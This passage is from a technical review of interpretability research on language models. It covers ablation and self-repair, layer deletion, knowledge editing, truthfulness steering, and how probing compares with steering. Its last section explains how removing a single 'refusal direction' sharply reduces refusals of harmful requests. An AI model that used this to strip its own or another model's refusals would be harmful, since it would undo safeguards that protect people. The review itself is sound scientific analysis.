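where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the partner. Any ablation that inserts a value v therefore has a dose of its own, λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Take an invented neuron with an activation of 6 on a true statement, 2 on its false partner and 5 on average over all prompts:

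| Inserted value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value (2 or 6) | −1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation (0) | −2 | +2 |
| Mean ablation (5) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resample ablation, donor value 8 | +2 | −2 |

Zero ablation reverses and doubles this neuron's signal on the true statement and doubles it in the normal direction on the false one, so it doesn't remove the signal from either. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose for a pair with a small Δ can be far from 0 because the formula divides by Δ.

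The next step is to measure how a later unit r, such as a neuron or a direction in an attention head's output, contributes at each dose:

1. Run the model on a statement with the first neuron, called the core, at dose λ.
2. Run it on the partner statement at the same dose and record r's activation.
3. Return to the first statement, keep the core at dose λ, and give r the recorded activation.

The resulting drop in the verdict margin is r's contribution, E_r(λ). It is positive if r supports the right verdict and negative if r works against it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the measurements lie close to a straight line:

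E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The intercept own_r is r's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. It can differ between true and false statements because r also gets information by other routes. The slope γ_r shows how strongly r's contribution depends on the core. Units with a positive slope are relays, which contribute less as the core's signal weakens. Units with a negative slope are counterweights. For example, a counterweight with own_r = 1 and γ_r = −3 lowers the margin by 2 in the normal run, but raises it by 1 at dose 0 and by 4 at dose −1. An ablation would make it look as if r had started to compensate for the lost signal, although its slope was the same throughout.

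Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later units whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth. Of these, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. A nonzero slope doesn't show that the relationship is linear, so the more important test used new doses. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ±0.5 with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. A unit that switched on only after the core's signal fell below some level would have stayed flat at first instead of following the line. The researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well, and the response levels off beyond dose −1.

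They also found that the size of a slope correlates with how closely the core's output direction matches the directions the later unit reads, which they calculated from the weights alone (rank correlations were between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models). This supports their view that the coupling exists before any ablation. But the alignment predicted the later units' normal contributions about as well, so it isn't specific to compensation.

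A straight line also doesn't rule out a dormant backup. The toy model's layer 16 would count as a counterweight, since its contribution rises steadily from 0 to 3 as layer 12's falls from 3 to 0. Showing that a unit opposes the verdict all along requires a negative contribution in the normal run as well as a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues report such a unit in each model. In Gemma, one neuron went from lowering the margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as they reduced the dose.

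Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined, far below the estimate from Rushing and Nanda. The two results are compatible because replacing a neuron's value with its value from a similar statement needn't shrink the residual stream, whereas removing a whole attention head usually does. The 4.5% limit applies to this intervention and is little evidence about ablation in general.

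### Two neurons and half a verdict

The same experiments found a surprisingly small core, made up of one neuron in layer 18 in Llama-3-8B and two neurons in each of the other models. Giving the core its partner's value reduced the verdict margin, summed over both statements, by 53% to 57%. A model of this size has several hundred thousand MLP neurons, so this is strong evidence that part of the true-or-false verdict is concentrated in very few of them.

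However, these percentages come from reversing the core's signal, which is a bigger change than removing it. If the margin also changes linearly with the dose, the neutral dose of 0 would reduce the margin by only half as much, or about 26% to 28%. Well over half of the verdict would then come from the rest of the model.

The Llama neuron's output weights promote "true" and "yes" and suppress "false", so the core may mainly turn a judgment into the answer word rather than make the judgment. Information about whether a particular statement is correct still has to come from earlier in the model. Even if the core carried the entire verdict, we wouldn't know where the model stores its facts or what determines whether it reports them honestly.

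Ahmad and colleagues tested one task at one token, and they leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer text. They looked for cores and counterweights only among units with readable output weights, but relevant units need not have them. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays reflects that selection. In models with two core neurons, changing both affected later units more than changing either one alone, so a counterweight may be responding to a signal from many components.

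### Deleting and reordering whole layers

Removing any one layer seems to do little harm in most cases, unless it is the first. Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that deleting any one layer after the first barely worsened a transformer's text predictions. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy when the change was away from the ends of the network. Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Both layers still run after a swap, so much of what they compute can't depend heavily on their order.

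Larger changes show the limits of this compensation. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped the middle layers of Llama2-7B, reversed or shuffled their order, and ran them in parallel. Performance declined gradually as they changed more layers, and running the layers in a random order worked better than skipping them. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the center one was far worse than skipping them. The middle layers can therefore use one another's output, but they compute different things.

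Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers, choosing blocks whose input and output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Llama-2-70B's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test barely fell until 40–50% of its layers were gone, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B and 20% for the Qwen models, so the share of layers that can be removed differs considerably between model families. Light retraining after the removal improved MMLU accuracy only modestly.

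A model can tolerate the loss of a layer because later layers don't need its result, or because they compensate. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked at this by skipping one layer of Llama-3.1-70B and measuring how much each later contribution changed:

‖c_ℓ − c̄_ℓ‖ / ‖c_ℓ‖

Here c_ℓ is layer ℓ's normal contribution and c̄_ℓ its contribution after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The late layers still mattered for predicting the current token, and Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers make largely independent adjustments to the prediction. The test used only ten math problems, but they recorded the largest change at any token, which makes the small values in the second half more convincing. A follow-up,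 *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), found underused depth in Qwen-2.5 across model sizes, training methods and levels of task difficulty, though it describes its measures as somewhat unstable.

Late layers also had little effect on predictions for later tokens, but the text in that experiment was fixed. When a model generates its own reply, a late layer that changes the first word from "Sorry" to "Sure" can change the rest of the reply.

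Which layers appear redundant depends on the test used. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares copying one layer's weights over another's with exchanging the two layers. Copying tests whether one layer can stand in for the other, while exchanging tests whether their order matters. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests identified different layers for removal, and removing those chosen by the exchange test did several times less damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the choices from both tests were about equally good. A common measure of how similar layers' activations are also did worse than the exchange test on Qwen. It selected layer 7, whose removal raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for layer 17, which the exchange test selected.

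### When text prediction survives and a behavior doesn't

These studies measure average performance, mostly on ordinary text or knowledge questions. A behavior that depends on a few tokens can disappear without noticeably changing that average. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a model refuses. If a deletion reversed all of those decisions and changed nothing else, 99.9% of predictions would stay the same.

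Removing layers hurts performance on some ordinary benchmarks more than others. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell as soon as they removed any layers, while its MMLU score stayed flat. The MMLU score held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, so longer answers didn't explain the difference. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts. Sun and colleagues likewise found that math was the most sensitive to layer order.

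Neither study tested refusal, honesty or sycophancy. Their results make it plausible that a model could keep most of its abilities after losing a layer that one of these behaviors depends on, but they don't show that such a layer exists. To find out, an experimenter has to measure the behavior itself, and also general performance to check for broad damage.

### Removing components together

The obvious way to expose a backup is to remove it along with the component it replaces. If D(A) is the damage from removing A, the interaction between two components is

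I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

A value of zero means the two losses add up. For the toy model's layers 12 and 16, the interaction is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3, so all the damage comes from losing both. The interaction can also be negative, for example if A and B are successive steps and losing either one already ruins the result.

Removing components one at a time can miss most of their importance as a group. In small networks trained to reverse or sort sequences, Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found early-layer components that hardly mattered individually. Removing them together did 14 times the damage that the single removals predicted. Ye presents them mainly as components whose importance gradient-based methods overestimate. But the joint result also suggests that their high gradient rankings partly reflected a group importance that single ablations missed.

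Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, 4,960 triples and more than four billion possible sets. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs. Even the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit form 67 million sets. Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete, meaning that it would respond to any removal as the whole model does. Removing random sets and whole classes of heads gave results consistent with completeness, but a search that added one head at a time found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

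Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid most of these combinations by starting from components already known to matter. For a known set S, they score every other component u by

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is gone − effect of removing u when S is present

The effect is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. A backup scores high, while a component that is irrelevant or equally important in both conditions scores near zero. Each candidate needs two evaluations, plus two that all candidates share, so testing the 141 heads other than the name movers in GPT-2 Small takes 284 evaluations.

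Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight known backups. In their runs, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct effect rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the damage of all the individual removals combined. A random backup outranked a random other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. (Guessing would give 50%.)

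The backups already had a small positive direct effect before the removal, which complicates both accounts of self-repair. They weren't entirely dormant, and as a group they weren't opposing the answer at the output. A head whose positive effect grows after the removal also has a negative slope under the dose law. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues also saw the backups' response grow as they removed more name movers, which fits a gradual response better than a switch.

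One experiment tested whether the eight top-scoring heads do the repairing by holding them at their normal outputs while the name movers were removed, so they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead. Adding the top-scoring heads to a circuit without backups also narrowed the gap between its response and the full model's from 0.47 to 0.24. Another selection method narrowed the gap to 0.18, but removing the heads it chose disturbed predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the top-scoring heads did.

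The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across four kinds of mechanism in GPT-2, scores and directly measured repair agreed in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected heads always improved an incomplete circuit more than random heads did, but they improved it more than the next most obvious candidates did in only five.

The method also depends on which heads it starts from. When Gong and colleagues replaced the three name movers with other trios of heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the known backups outranked other heads only 40% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A researcher looking for backups to refusal would therefore first have to identify refusal's main components correctly.

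## Whether successful steering or editing shows where truthfulness is located

Researchers often try to confirm where a behavior is located by changing the suspected site and checking whether the behavior changes. If altering a few attention heads makes a model answer more truthfully, that does not by itself show that truthfulness is located in those heads. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that such an experiment leaves three questions open: whether edits work better at sites with stronger evidence of location, whether the behavior could change without an edit at that site, and whether editing another site would have worked just as well. To answer them, researchers also have to edit sites they don't suspect.

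Hase and colleagues edited stored facts, such as the city a landmark is in. Storing facts isn't the same as being truthful, but the inference from a successful edit to a location is the same for both.

### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng and colleagues introduced both methods in 2022. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which one of the two runs uses a damaged version of the same prompt:

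1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the activations. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one token over a few neighboring layers. The share of the lost probability that returns is the tracing effect.

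On average over many facts, MLPs in the early and middle layers have the largest effect at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs recall the fact, and designed ROME to edit one of them.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. At the subject's last token, the neuron activations form a key k, and the matrix returns a value, Wk. To change the fact, ROME needs a matrix that returns a new value v* for the same key. The simplest solution is

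W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. ROME modifies this formula so that the edit changes the matrix's outputs for other subjects' keys as little as possible.

The new value v* comes from a search for a vector that makes the model give the new answer. The search would work even if the old fact were stored elsewhere, as long as later layers respond to what the edited MLP writes.

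### Tracing doesn't predict where edits work

If facts are stored where tracing finds them, an edit to a fact should work best at the layers with a large tracing effect for that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Many of these facts had their largest effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers and scored success as

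(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer.

They then used regression to measure how much of the variation in editing success each factor explains. With ROME, the choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was close to zero at most layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, it was −0.13, meaning that edits worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect.

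Tracing may have explained little because there was little variation left to explain. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at that one layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and problems, some of which left far more variation unexplained. They designed these problems to resemble causal tracing more closely, in case the mismatch came from comparing two different tasks. The table uses their example, a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is. Its last column gives the largest increase in explained variance, in percentage points, from adding the tracing effect as a predictor alongside the edited layer.

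| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the model's answer to the noisy prompt | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely on the noisy prompt | 3.2 |

The maximum is over four methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers), fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers, with both kinds of fine-tuning limiting how far each weight can move. When one layer was fine-tuned for tracing reversal, the choice of layer explained only 6.7% of the variation, and tracing explained none of the rest. So the overall result can't be due to a lack of variation left for tracing to explain.

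Fact forcing is the exception, because with fine-tuning, tracing effects and editing success were clearly positively related. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy input, which only this editing problem shares with causal tracing. Even so, tracing explained less than a tenth of the variation in editing success that the choice of layer left unexplained, and always editing an early-to-middle layer would still work better than using tracing to choose one. There is also no practical need to edit a model's response to random noise.

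Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override what five or ten others contribute. This surprised them, because later layers should depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. It is somewhat less surprising given the experiments in which swapping neighboring layers did little harm. They also checked whether facts are spread so widely that an edit at any layer reaches part of them. The result was nearly the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, which counts against that explanation.

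### What tracing still shows

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing identifies which activations carry information about a fact during a run, and they don't conclude that the method is wrong. Tracing tests whether restored activity is sufficient for the answer, and editing tests whether new weights are sufficient for a different answer. Neither directly tests where the old association is stored, so their results can differ without either being wrong.

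The finding also concerns individual facts, and tracing and editing agree better when results are averaged across facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports edits to models that fill in masked tokens in any order rather than left to right. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers but worked best in the early-to-middle layers, which partly overlapped with the range found by tracing. Token position mattered more than layer, with edits strongest at the last token of the subject, as tracing suggested, and much weaker after it. Tracing can therefore narrow down the position and rough depth without identifying the best layer for a particular fact.

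The layer identified for a fact may depend on how the prompt is worded. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. This is only one fact, but such variation is a problem for any method that has to choose a single layer to edit.

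### Truthfulness in 16 heads, or in any 16 heads

The best-known example of steering for truthfulness is inference-time intervention (ITI), from Li, Patel and colleagues. ITI trains a probe on each attention head's output to distinguish true from false answers, selects the heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a vector to their outputs while the model writes. The vector points from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. Steering 16 of a model's 1,024 heads made its answers more truthful, and steering all 1,024 worked no better, which looks like good evidence that those 16 heads have a special role in truthfulness.

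*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) repeated the experiment on Alpaca-7B, and its first results strengthened the case that truthfulness is located in particular heads. It used TruthfulQA and multiplied a truthfulness score by an informativeness score, so a model couldn't do well just by declining to answer. Steering the 16 probed heads worked clearly better than steering random heads, which were tested in 16 sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering random heads often had no noticeable effect.

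The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because ITI uses the same activations to select the heads and to calculate the vectors. A head with a poor probe may also get a noisy vector, so steering it could fail even if a better vector would work. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads and compared those edits.

They trained on pairs of a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻ to the same question. If π is the edited model's probability for an answer and π₀ the original model's, training minimizes

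(log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] − 1/(2τ))²

The first two terms measure how much the edit has increased the true answer's advantage over the false one, and the third sets a target for the increase. With τ = 0.1, one of the values they used, the target is 5, and reaching it multiplies the odds of the true answer relative to the false one by about 148. Training doesn't reward going beyond the target, which limits damage to the rest of the model's behavior.

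They confined the edit to chosen heads by giving it this form in each layer:

new state = old state + (a·o) Σ_h W_h b_h

Here o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, W_h is the matrix that writes head h's output to the residual stream, and b_h is the vector added to that head's output. Only the chosen heads get a nonzero b_h. The factor a·o adjusts the strength of the push to the current text, whereas ITI uses a fixed strength.

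The optimized edit at the 16 probed heads worked far better than ITI, and about as well as the same training applied to all heads. On its own, this would have been stronger evidence than ITI provided that truthfulness is located at those heads. But optimized edits at the random heads often worked just as well, including at the same random heads where ITI had failed.

An edit to 16 heads might still have enough freedom to produce almost any behavior, so Wang and Veitch tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For 5 of them, training the edit on that head alone worked as well as training it on all heads. None of the five had a high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, roughly 100 to 400 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well on their own. The other 19 heads did worse, so the choice of head matters, but probe accuracy doesn't seem to determine which heads work.

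### How far the result reaches

The single-head edits are not fully local. In Wang and Veitch's description, only b_h is limited to the chosen head, while the vector a takes input from all 32 heads in the layer. An edit applied through one head can therefore use information about truth from other heads, possibly including those the probes had selected. Testing a version with a fixed strength, or one that restricts the vector a to the edited head, would show how much this matters. A single-head edit also has 4,224 trained numbers (4,096 in a and 128 in b_h), adjusted on 6,560 pairs of answers. That is a tiny number compared with the model's 7 billion weights, but it is enough to make the head do something it didn't do before.

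The experiment covers one model, and the edits were trained and tested on different questions from one dataset, TruthfulQA. A general tendency to reject popular myths would raise the TruthfulQA score without affecting honesty in other situations. We don't know whether editing random heads would work as well on a test of lying under pressure, or in a much larger model.

One counterexample is enough to prove that a successful edit doesn't show where a behavior is located. Wang and Veitch also suggest that truthfulness doesn't appear to be localizable. This stronger claim needs more evidence, because a behavior can have many places where an edit works but only a few where the model normally computes it, as refusal does in the toy model.

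The probed heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which are based on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, not on what it writes. These heads may have some connection to what the model represents as true, but Wang and Veitch caution that the advantage isn't rigorous evidence either.

### Reading and steering work best at different depths

If probing and steering both located a concept, they should work best at the same layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for emotion in three models that process text, audio and images. The depths below run from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

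| Model | Best depth for probing | Best depth for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Steering worked best between 0.48 and 0.74 of the way through the model, while the best depth for probing ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. The researchers had decided in advance to count probing and steering as dissociated if their peaks were at least five layers apart or if the correlation between their performance across layers was below 0.30. All three models met only the first criterion. Their peaks were far apart, but layers that were good for probing still tended to be somewhat better for steering.

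The headline 26-fold difference in Qwen comes from comparing steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering toward joy at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the joy score of the model's text by 0.55, while steering at the last layer, where probing worked best, raised it by 0.02. Layer 18 alone gave 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer. Both ratios are unstable because the divisor is close to zero. But a larger sweep over all 28 layers again found an effect at layer 18 (0.19) and almost none at the last layer, so the difference itself is credible. The steering peak in MiniCPM is less certain, since steering four layers of that model at once had no clear effect.

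Steering can be expected to have a weak effect at the last layer, because no later layer can process the change. It can only shift the next-token scores directly. Wang, Dang and colleagues propose that steering works best once the concept is readable in the model but before its next word is largely settled. They turned this into a formula with two thresholds, which they fitted separately to each model. The formula predicted the best layer for steering exactly in Qwen, but was off by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. Because both thresholds were adjusted for each model, the close fits in Qwen and Phi-4 aren't strong support for the proposal.

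*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) makes the comparison for truthfulness, again with TruthfulQA. The first number in each cell is the chance that the best probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). The second is how much steering increased the true answer's log-probability lead over the best false answer.

| Relative depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
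|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.886 / −0.02 | 0.874 / 0.06 | 0.821 / 0.01 |
| 0.31 | 0.946 / 0.46 | 0.932 / 0.27 | 0.927 / 0.25 |
| 0.44 | 0.960 / 0.33 | 0.961 / 0.60 | 0.968 / 0.56 |
| 0.56 | 0.952 / 0.12 | 0.965 / 0.29 | 0.964 / 0.05 |
| 0.88 | 0.937 / 0.01 | 0.945 / 0.14 | 0.949 / 0.03 |

In these models, probe accuracy and steering effect peak only a few layers apart. They differ more in later layers, where truth remains easy to read with a probe but steering loses most of its effect. This would be expected if a signal stays in the residual stream after the layers that respond to it have run. A probe that works at 0.88 of the depth of these models is therefore poor evidence that steering there will make answers more truthful.

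Sadeghi and Becker limited the strength of each push by its side effects on unrelated text, but they set the limit separately for each layer, so effects at different depths are not strictly comparable. But in Llama, the limit was about 15 times looser at the deepest layer in the table than at the shallowest, so an unusually strict limit doesn't explain the weak effect late in the model.

These results don't support a single best range of layers for steering. Steering for truthfulness had the largest effect at 0.31 to 0.44 of the model's depth, below the range that Wang, Dang and colleagues found for emotion. For sentiment in reviews, the effect in Llama and Qwen was largest at the deepest layer Sadeghi and Becker tested. Their sentiment score uses only the next token, which steering at a late layer can change directly, while a truthful answer takes many tokens. The best layer for steering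 seems to depend on both the model and how the experimenter measures the behavior.

### Why an accurate probe can be a poor push

Probing and steering also work best along different directions within the same layer. Suppose one number in the residual stream equals t + n, where t is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and n is unrelated noise. A second number equals n. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves t. But on average, true and false statements differ only in the first number, so a push along that difference changes only the first number. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction raises the first number by 0.71 and lowers the second by 0.71, which may disturb whatever the model uses the second number for.

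Sadeghi and Becker studied this with a family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the mean states for true and false answers, and Σ describes how the states vary within each group. A small λ corrects for that variation, as the probe in the example does, while a very large λ leaves only the mean difference. At the main layer in each model, steering along the best truthfulness probe changed the answers only 21–64% as much as steering along the mean difference, with the same side effects. In Gemma, the mean difference was hardly better than guessing as a probe (0.596), but steering along it worked. Across ten depths, three models and two concepts, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases.

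The choice of direction may also explain why the effects of some pushes fade. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate how happy or sad a story was and tried to steer its ratings. When they pushed along a probe's direction at layer 8 alone, probes at the next few layers detected the change, but it soon disappeared and the ratings stayed the same. Pushing at every layer from 7 to 14 made the change last to the output.

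Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair. But pushing along the mean difference at a single layer worked without this fading. If later layers generally restored the original rating, they should have counteracted that push too. They may instead have made little use of the probe's direction. The added vector could even still be in the stream, since the probes at later layers measure different directions. The experiment also doesn't separate two advantages of the multi-layer push, which adds more in total and uses a direction fitted to each layer.

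A failed attempt to steer a model at one layer is weak evidence that the layer isn't involved in truthfulness, because another direction might have worked there. If steering eight layers together succeeds, the experimenter still doesn't know which of the eight were needed.

### When a readout does predict a good layer

Other researchers have used readouts to choose steering layers with some success. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, steered three models for five behaviors, including sycophancy and hallucination. For each layer they projected the training examples onto the mean difference and calculated

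d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

where + and − stand for examples with and without the behavior. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97%, and the top three did nearly as well when the models wrote full answers.

These results may conflict less with the dissociation than they seem to. An ordinary probe can use any direction, whereas d′ measures how well the examples separate along the direction used for steering. The results are also medians, and the chosen layer was sometimes a poor one. For hallucination in Gemma, the top-ranked layer raised the score from 0.32 to 0.72, but the best layer reached 0.96. For sycophancy in Llama, the top-ranked layer lowered the score slightly, from 0.86 to 0.82. None of Hundia and colleagues' three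 ways of choosing a layer is random. If many layers steer almost equally well, a random choice could recover much of the improvement too.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens instead and found rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 between the lens's readings and steering success at each layer. Hundia and colleagues note that this method needs a behavior that corresponds to one known token, so it doesn't extend easily to sycophancy or hallucination. In speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found a correlation of 0.64 between probe accuracy and steering benefit in one setup and almost exactly zero in another. A readout can thus save engineers a lot of trial and error for some behaviors, but they have to check its value for each one.

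### What a successful edit can show

A successful edit shows that a change at the site is sufficient to change the behavior, given the rest of the model. A simple activation swap shows this for activations the model produced itself. An optimized edit shows it only for the trained change, which may be unrelated to what the site normally does. Neither result shows that the site is necessary for the behavior or that it stores the behavior.

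An experimenter can also show that a site is unusually efficient, meaning that a smaller intervention is enough to change the behavior there than elsewhere. This requires running the same search at many random sites, with the same training data, number of trained weights and limit on side effects. If a suspected set of heads were no better than a random set, it would beat 99 random sets of the same size only one time in a hundred. The random heads should come from the same layers as the suspected ones, since otherwise the test may only show that some layers are easier to edit. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated behavior, such as sentiment, also helps. A site that is equally efficient for both is probably just a convenient place to influence the output.

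By this standard, the original ITI result shows that the probed heads were more efficient than random ones for one simple kind of edit, although noisier vectors at the random heads may account for part of the difference. The probed heads' advantage in written answers disappeared once Wang and Veitch optimized the edits, so a claim of efficiency has to specify the kind of edit.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) applies a similar test to AI agents that make mistakes during a task. It compares ordinary fine-tuning on human corrections with fine-tuning restricted to layers identified by causal tests, such as layers 24 to 31 in a Qwen model. The restricted version succeeded only if it passed the same checks while training at most a third as many weights, and did at least as well on either remaining errors or side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning was usually hard to beat, but in all three Qwen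 runs it damaged behavior the model should have kept. The depth of the strongest causal effect didn't predict which new model families would benefit from the restricted version, so even a well-controlled success in one family may not carry over to another.

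## Where different methods place refusal

Researchers have applied most of the methods described so far to refusal, and they place it in very different layers. Most of these studies number layers from 0, so layer 31 is the last in a 32-layer model. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, separate refused from answered requests best at layer 22. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traced refusal in the same model mainly to layers 1 to 6 and layer 31. Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several kinds of claim, but some of the findings do conflict.

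### One direction at many depths

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average state on harmful and harmless instructions at every layer, at the tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction. They chose one of the resulting difference vectors for each model as its refusal direction, r. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga, while removing it made them refuse far fewer harmful ones.

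This became the best-known evidence that refusal is simple inside a model, but it doesn't place refusal at a layer. Any layer can add to the amount of r in the residual stream, which is a running sum. The removal experiments removed r at every layer and token position at once, so they show that refusal depends on r but not where. The addition experiments added r at one layer, but as in the toy model, adding a direction can work at a layer that normally plays no part in refusal.

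Each direction has a layer number, which identifies the layer whose averages gave the most effective vector. These range from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B (26% of the model's depth) to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B (78%). The depth also varies within a family, with the direction for Llama-2 13B coming from layer 26 of 40 (65%). Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers because a vector from there might only block particular words, such as the "I" in "I cannot". That left layers 0 to 63 in an 80-layer model, so the layer chosen for Qwen 72B was the second-to-last one allowed.

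In the smallest model, the eight attention heads that write most strongly along r at the last token attend mainly to the instruction. They therefore probably fetch information about it, much as layer 8 does in the toy model.

### More directions, and two signals

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradient-based optimization instead of averages. They found whole regions of vectors that all control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every nonzero combination

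λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ_i below 0

where the vectors b_1 to b_N are perpendicular to one another. Perpendicular directions can still interact, because later layers are nonlinear, and removing one direction may change how strongly the model expresses another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore count two directions as independent only if an intervention on one leaves the other unaffected across layers. They found several refusal directions that pass this stricter test.

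These results concern the number of directions. They don't help locate refusal by depth, because for each model the search for a single direction took place at the layer that had already supplied the average difference. The directions were also found by optimization, so the model may not normally use them, as with the optimized truthfulness edits. Finding several directions that work is therefore weaker evidence for several natural mechanisms than it may seem.

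*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) instead computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of the 11 gave much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. To explain this, the paper proposes that all kinds of refusal share a core set of features, and that each kind also has features of its own that affect how the model words its refusal.

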